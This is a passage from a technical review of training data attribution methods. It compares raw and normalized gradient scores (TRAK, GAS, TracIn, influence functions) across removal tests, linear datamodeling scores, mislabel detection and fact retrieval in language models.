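Another comparison in the same paper did change how much confident tokens count. TRAK's original version for language models sums the logit gradients of all tokens and multiplies the total by one minus the average token probability. Using this version lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001. That factor varied only between 0.6 and 1.0 and had little effect itself, so the drop seems to have come from weighting every token's logit gradient equally.

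Yu and colleagues saw the opposite with made-up functions, where dividing each token's gradient by 1−p raised recall. The two tests differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that the confident tokens in ordinary sentences are mostly grammar and common phrases, which match almost any question, while those in the documents about made-up functions often stated the fact itself.

Chang and colleagues also searched the model's entire pre-training data, 365 million passages, using gradients from the final checkpoint. The share of top-ranked passages that stated the queried fact was highest for moderately common facts and dropped for those whose two entities appeared together at least 10,000 times. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have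 learned the most common facts early, leaving small gradients at the end, but they also blame flawed questions, such as one about the location of "City". Repeating the search with earlier checkpoints would help separate the two explanations.

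## How corrected and uncorrected scores compare under different tests

Rescaling gradients to length 1 greatly improves the search for planted examples, but it has made little difference in tests of how well the scores predict the results of retraining. The results differ because a method can find planted examples just by ranking them at the top, while predicting a retrained model's output also requires scores with the right relative sizes.

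### Removing the top-ranked examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested renormalization on data with no planted examples. In each trial, they took two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and pretrained a ResNet9 network on the other eight. They fine-tuned copies of this network to tell the two classes apart and picked a test image that the copies misclassified 10% to 20% of the time. Each estimator then ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction for that test image.

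Next, they removed the top-ranked images, fine-tuned 20 new networks from the same pretrained parameters, and counted how many misclassified the test image. A better ranking should produce more errors. There were 30 trials for each of five class pairs, so each estimator's average at each removal fraction comes from 3,000 networks.

Renormalization raised the average error at every removal fraction, for both influence functions and TracIn-based methods. The layerwise version usually did best, although plain GAS did slightly better at large fractions. Renormalized influence functions matched GAS up to about 5% removal. From 10% onwards they stopped improving and their lead over ordinary influence functions narrowed, while GAS kept its lead over TracInCP. Representer points did worse than removing images at random, so Hammoudeh and Lowd left them out of the comparison.

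The test probably favors renormalized scores because it measures the effect of removing images as a group. Removing many images whose gradients match the test image's also removes near-copies that could have replaced one another.

The experiment used only test images the networks were already unsure about, which makes the effects of removal easier to measure but leaves confident predictions untested. The highest-ranked training images also probably have mostly the same label as the test image. Removing 1,000 images from one class of 5,000 would favor the other class even if the ranking within the class were arbitrary. Comparing against the removal of random images with the test image's label would show how much of the effect comes from this imbalance.

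### Similar examples and influential examples

Removal tests by Park and colleagues show how much similarity and influence can differ. The tests didn't include renormalized scores, but the results are relevant to any method that compares directions, because comparing directions measures similarity.

One test used CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, Park and colleagues removed the top-ranked training examples, retrained the model ten times, and measured how much the similarity between its representations of the image and the caption fell. Removing the 400 examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbors in CLIP's representation lowered it by 0.11, and removing TracIn's top-ranked examples had no significant effect. For one test image, the nearest neighbor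 had a negative TRAK score, meaning it probably made the match harder to learn.

They also took 50 facts that the language model mT5-small had learned from about 1.56 million short texts. They removed texts that might have taught it these facts, repeated the fine-tuning, and measured how far accuracy fell from 100%. The table also shows how well each method retrieved texts stating the fact in question, measured by mean reciprocal rank on the full benchmark:

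| Method of choosing texts | Retrieval score | Texts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.42 | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.77 | 18,146 | 10 points |
| Benchmark's own labels | – | 10,780 | 12 points |

Keyword search is much better than TRAK at retrieval but much worse at finding texts whose removal changes the model's answers. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly even without any of the texts labelled as stating the facts. Park and colleagues suggest that the model could combine other facts or learn from patterns of wording. For instance, a text calling people from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" might help it answer that people from Korea are "Korean". Errors in the labels may also have contributed.

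HAIF and dividing token gradients by 1−p also passed retrieval tests in the earlier experiments on language models. Those results show that the corrected scores can find texts containing the answer, but not that removing those texts would change the model's answer. The gap between retrieval and removal results is probably smaller for invented facts, because the model has no other source for them.

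### The linear datamodeling score

Removal tests use only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, uses every score. For each random subset of the training data, the scores of its examples are added up to predict the output of a model retrained on that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. It is 1 if the predictions put all the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the LDS, but the relative sizes of the scores matter because they are added together.

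In their main comparison, Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models on each half to average out random differences between runs. The output was the logit, and they averaged the results over 2,000 test examples. These are the scores for four tasks, with the number of models each method used in parentheses:

| Task | TRAK | TracInCP | Influence functions |
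|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 images | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | – |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

They give no separate LDS for GAS but describe its performance as generally "indistinguishable from that of TracIn". They conclude that neither method makes useful predictions about retraining in these settings. TRAK does much better, although it keeps the factor 1−p_i that GAS removes.

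A second comparison on CIFAR-10 does include GAS. For 1,000 test images, Park and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and datamodel weights, which come from retraining many networks. They included only training images with nonzero weights. The correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks, 0.03 for both GAS and influence functions, and 0.00 for TracIn. Random scores gave −0.03, so the result for GAS is barely distinguishable from chance.

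In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the dot product and the cosine of final gradients on a logistic regression and a small neural network, both trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. Both scores had a better-than-chance LDS for both models, and neither stood out. When they removed one image at a time, both scores predicted the effects better than chance for the logistic regression, but no method they tested did so for the neural network. For a larger image network and for music and text generators, only TRAK averaged over several models achieved a useful LDS.

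### Good rankings that make poor predictions

Because the LDS adds up all the scores, small errors on irrelevant examples can lower it even when the ranking is correct. Suppose a prediction depends equally on 50 of 10,000 training examples. Each of the 50 has a cosine of 0.5 with the test gradient, while the other 9,950 have random cosines with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The 50 relevant examples will almost certainly rank as the top 50, which is a perfect result in a search for planted examples.

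In a random half of the data, the number of relevant examples varies by about 3.5 from its average of 25, which changes their summed score by about 1.8. The irrelevant scores add random variation of about 5. The correlation between predicted and true outputs is therefore only about 0.33, even if retraining adds no noise. Setting the smallest scores to zero would solve the problem in this case.

That can't explain the low correlation between GAS and the datamodel weights, because Park and colleagues had already excluded images with a weight of zero. Also, neither a cosine nor θ-RelatIF can distinguish an isolated example from one of ten copies, although removing the isolated example has a very different effect from removing one copy.

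The LDS can also miss influence that GAS detects. If the handwritten zeros were part of an LDS test, nearly every random half of the data would contain between 60 and 90 of the 150, which would probably be enough for the model to label a test zero correctly every time. The logit would vary little between subsets, so identifying the zeros would barely raise a method's score. Even with only ten identical copies of an example, a test with 100 subsets would usually have none that leaves out all ten.

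A low LDS is therefore weak evidence against using GAS to find a redundant group, but much stronger evidence against adding up GAS scores to predict the effect of removing a varied set of examples.

### What separates TRAK from the other methods

TRAK and GAS differ in more than the confidence factor, so the LDS table alone doesn't show that removing this factor is a mistake. The ablation on CIFAR-2 suggests that the inverse matrix is the most important difference. Removing it lowered TRAK's LDS to the same value as TracInCP's in the table, while removing the factor 1−p_i lowered TRAK's LDS by only about a fifth. A score that ignores the training example's confidence can therefore predict retraining fairly well if it accounts for how the examples' gradients overlap.

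GAS doesn't use an inverse matrix. These comparisons didn't include a full-network version of GAS that does, so we can't tell from the results how much the normalization itself helps or hurts.

Averaging over models also helps TRAK, but it isn't the main difference from TracInCP. TRAK reached 0.096 on CIFAR-2 with a single model, while TracInCP reached 0.056 with 100 models.

The influence functions in the table had a further disadvantage because Park and colleagues applied them only to the last layer. Including more layers made the calculation unstable or used too much memory. TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 with 100 models also fell from 0.413 for the whole network to 0.120 with only the last layer.

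Influence functions do far better when the inverse Hessian is accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, a method for computing H⁻¹g_test more precisely. The usual approach repeatedly corrects a rough estimate, which converges quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply but slowly where it is nearly flat. Stopping after J steps of size α has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ), or about 0.1 for 1,000 steps of size 0.01.

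ASTRA starts from EKFAC, an approximation that takes less compute and treats the network's layers as independent. It uses EKFAC to take larger steps in the flatter directions, and it usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. With ASTRA, influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several models often raised this to about 0.6. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 using EKFAC alone.

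These scores don't rescale the training gradients, so each still contains the factor 1−p_i. The inverse Hessian can offset much of that factor, but only if it is accurate in directions with low curvature. In tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, restricting the calculation to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS. The score of an isolated memorized example also depends on low curvature, which suggests that a better inverse should reduce the underestimate for such examples. The paper doesn't report results for these examples separately.

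A low LDS for raw influence functions can come from a poor Hessian approximation rather than the low-loss penalty, and even a high LDS doesn't rule out large errors for a few memorized examples.

### Finding mislabelled data

For finding mislabelled training examples, gradient length is useful information, because these examples tend to keep long gradients. The usual method ranks examples by self-influence, which for a dot product is the squared length of the gradient. With a cosine, it is

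(g_i · g_i) / (length of g_i)² = 1

for every example whose gradient isn't zero. Deng and colleagues point out that the cosine therefore can't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. GAS has the same problem, since its self-influence is just the sum of the learning rates at the saved checkpoints.

Deng and colleagues changed some of the training labels and measured how well each method ranked the relabeled images above the rest. For the logistic regression and the small neural network, most methods did better than chance and some were almost perfect, but the cosine did no better than chance. For a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, every method did much worse, and only TRAK stayed above chance.

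The problem doesn't affect every normalized score. ℓ-RelatIF divides by the square root of g_i · H⁻¹g_i, so its self-influence is

(g_i · H⁻¹g_i) / √(g_i · H⁻¹g_i) = √(g_i · H⁻¹g_i)

If both methods use the same matrix, this is the square root of the ordinary influence function's self-influence, so they rank the examples in the same order. Normalization removes the information only when it cancels the length of both gradients.

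Raw self-influence can also fail to separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones once a network has memorized the wrong labels. An automobile labelled as a truck might have p = 0.998 at the end of training. Its squared gradient contains the factor (1−p)² = 0.000004, as does the squared gradient of a correctly labelled image with the same probability. Scores from checkpoints saved before the network memorized the label can still distinguish the two images, as in the earlier experiment where different checkpoints revealed different mislabelled classes.

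TRAK may do better on the larger network because it averages 1−p_i over several networks, some of which may have been trained without the mislabelled image.

### Raw and normalized gradients in language models

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares raw, unit-length, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients in language models, and eight methods that don't use gradients. It covers seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, it measures how closely the methods agree on 1,000 random documents.

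The gradient methods represented the documents similarly, but their full rankings were much less similar. Dividing by length never changes a score's sign, so raw and unit-length scores always match on whether a document helps or harms a prediction, but they can differ on which documents matter most.

The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy between gradient methods was generally above 0.75, even when their rank correlation was close to zero, as with plain gradient similarity and the Hessian-adjusted scores. The paper interprets this as agreement on the relative importance of individual documents.

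That interpretation may be too generous. The test fits a separate weight for each test example, and the weight can be negative, so a ranking would count as perfectly predictable from its exact reverse. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero, the methods probably agree on some test examples and give nearly reversed rankings on others. Someone using one score in place of another to save compute would need to know which case applied.

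None of these measurements involves retraining without particular documents. They show that the choice of normalization can change a ranking, but not which ranking is more accurate.

*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* examines what a high gradient cosine means. It takes questions from five benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and code, and presents each set in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON. This design separates the task from the answer format, because the two usually go together in real datasets.

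The paper compares gradients across the 35 combinations, using 64 examples from each, and adjusts the average cosines for variation within each set. The adjusted cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same answer format, and about 0 between the same questions in different types of format. This pattern held for eight models from four families and from early pre-training onwards.

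The study also covers the training data that LESS, the selection method based on gradient cosines, had chosen for three benchmarks, taking 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each. For the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Worked solutions were 2.4 times as common for a benchmark of harder reasoning problems, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for a short-answer benchmark.

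Dividing by the gradient's length can't correct the bias toward examples in the matching format, because format affects the gradient's direction. Raw dot products use the same directions, so they probably have the same bias, along with the effect of length. But favoring these examples isn't always an error, because, as the paper acknowledges, examples in the right format often improve benchmark results. If removing them makes the model answer in the wrong format, they did influence it, even if they taught it nothing about the subject.

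*CompassPlay* (2026) compares the cosine and the dot product as training rewards in a small experiment. One model proposes problems for another to solve and earns a reward when a problem's gradient aligns with a reference gradient. With the dot product, the proposer can also increase its reward by finding problems with longer gradients. The dot product led on unfamiliar types of problem for most of training, but the cosine overtook it around step 160. Over the last 50 steps, average accuracy with the cosine was 58.3% on familiar types and 48.1% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the dot product. Each figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that rewarding longer gradients leads the proposer to choose less useful problems late in training.

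### Choosing a score

The best score depends on how someone plans to use it:

| Purpose | Best-supported choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find a group that may have caused one prediction | GAS or its layerwise form | The group may resemble the test example without affecting the prediction |
| Predict outputs after removing varied sets of data | TRAK, or influence functions with an accurate inverse Hessian | Errors for a few memorized examples can go unnoticed |
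| Estimate the effect of removing one memorized example | Influence functions with the leverage correction | The direct evidence comes from logistic regression |
| Find mislabelled examples | Raw self-influence over several checkpoints, or TRAK | A network may already have memorized the wrong labels |
| Find texts that state a fact | Keyword search, or scores that correct each token for confidence | Removing the texts may not change the answer |

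It is unclear from these results whether raw or normalized scores are better for choosing fine-tuning data. Comparing the answer formats in the selected examples with those in the pool would at least show whether a method selects mainly by format.

Computing both kinds of score takes little more work than computing one. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses the cosine to explain language model outputs, so that long gradients don't dominate, and computes it from dot products stored separately for each part of the network. The same dot products give the raw score for the whole network or any part of it. An example that ranks high by cosine but low by dot product has a short gradient that is well aligned with the test gradient. Many such examples may be a group that the model has learned to predict confidently. Retraining a few times without the whole group would test whether the test prediction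 depends on it.
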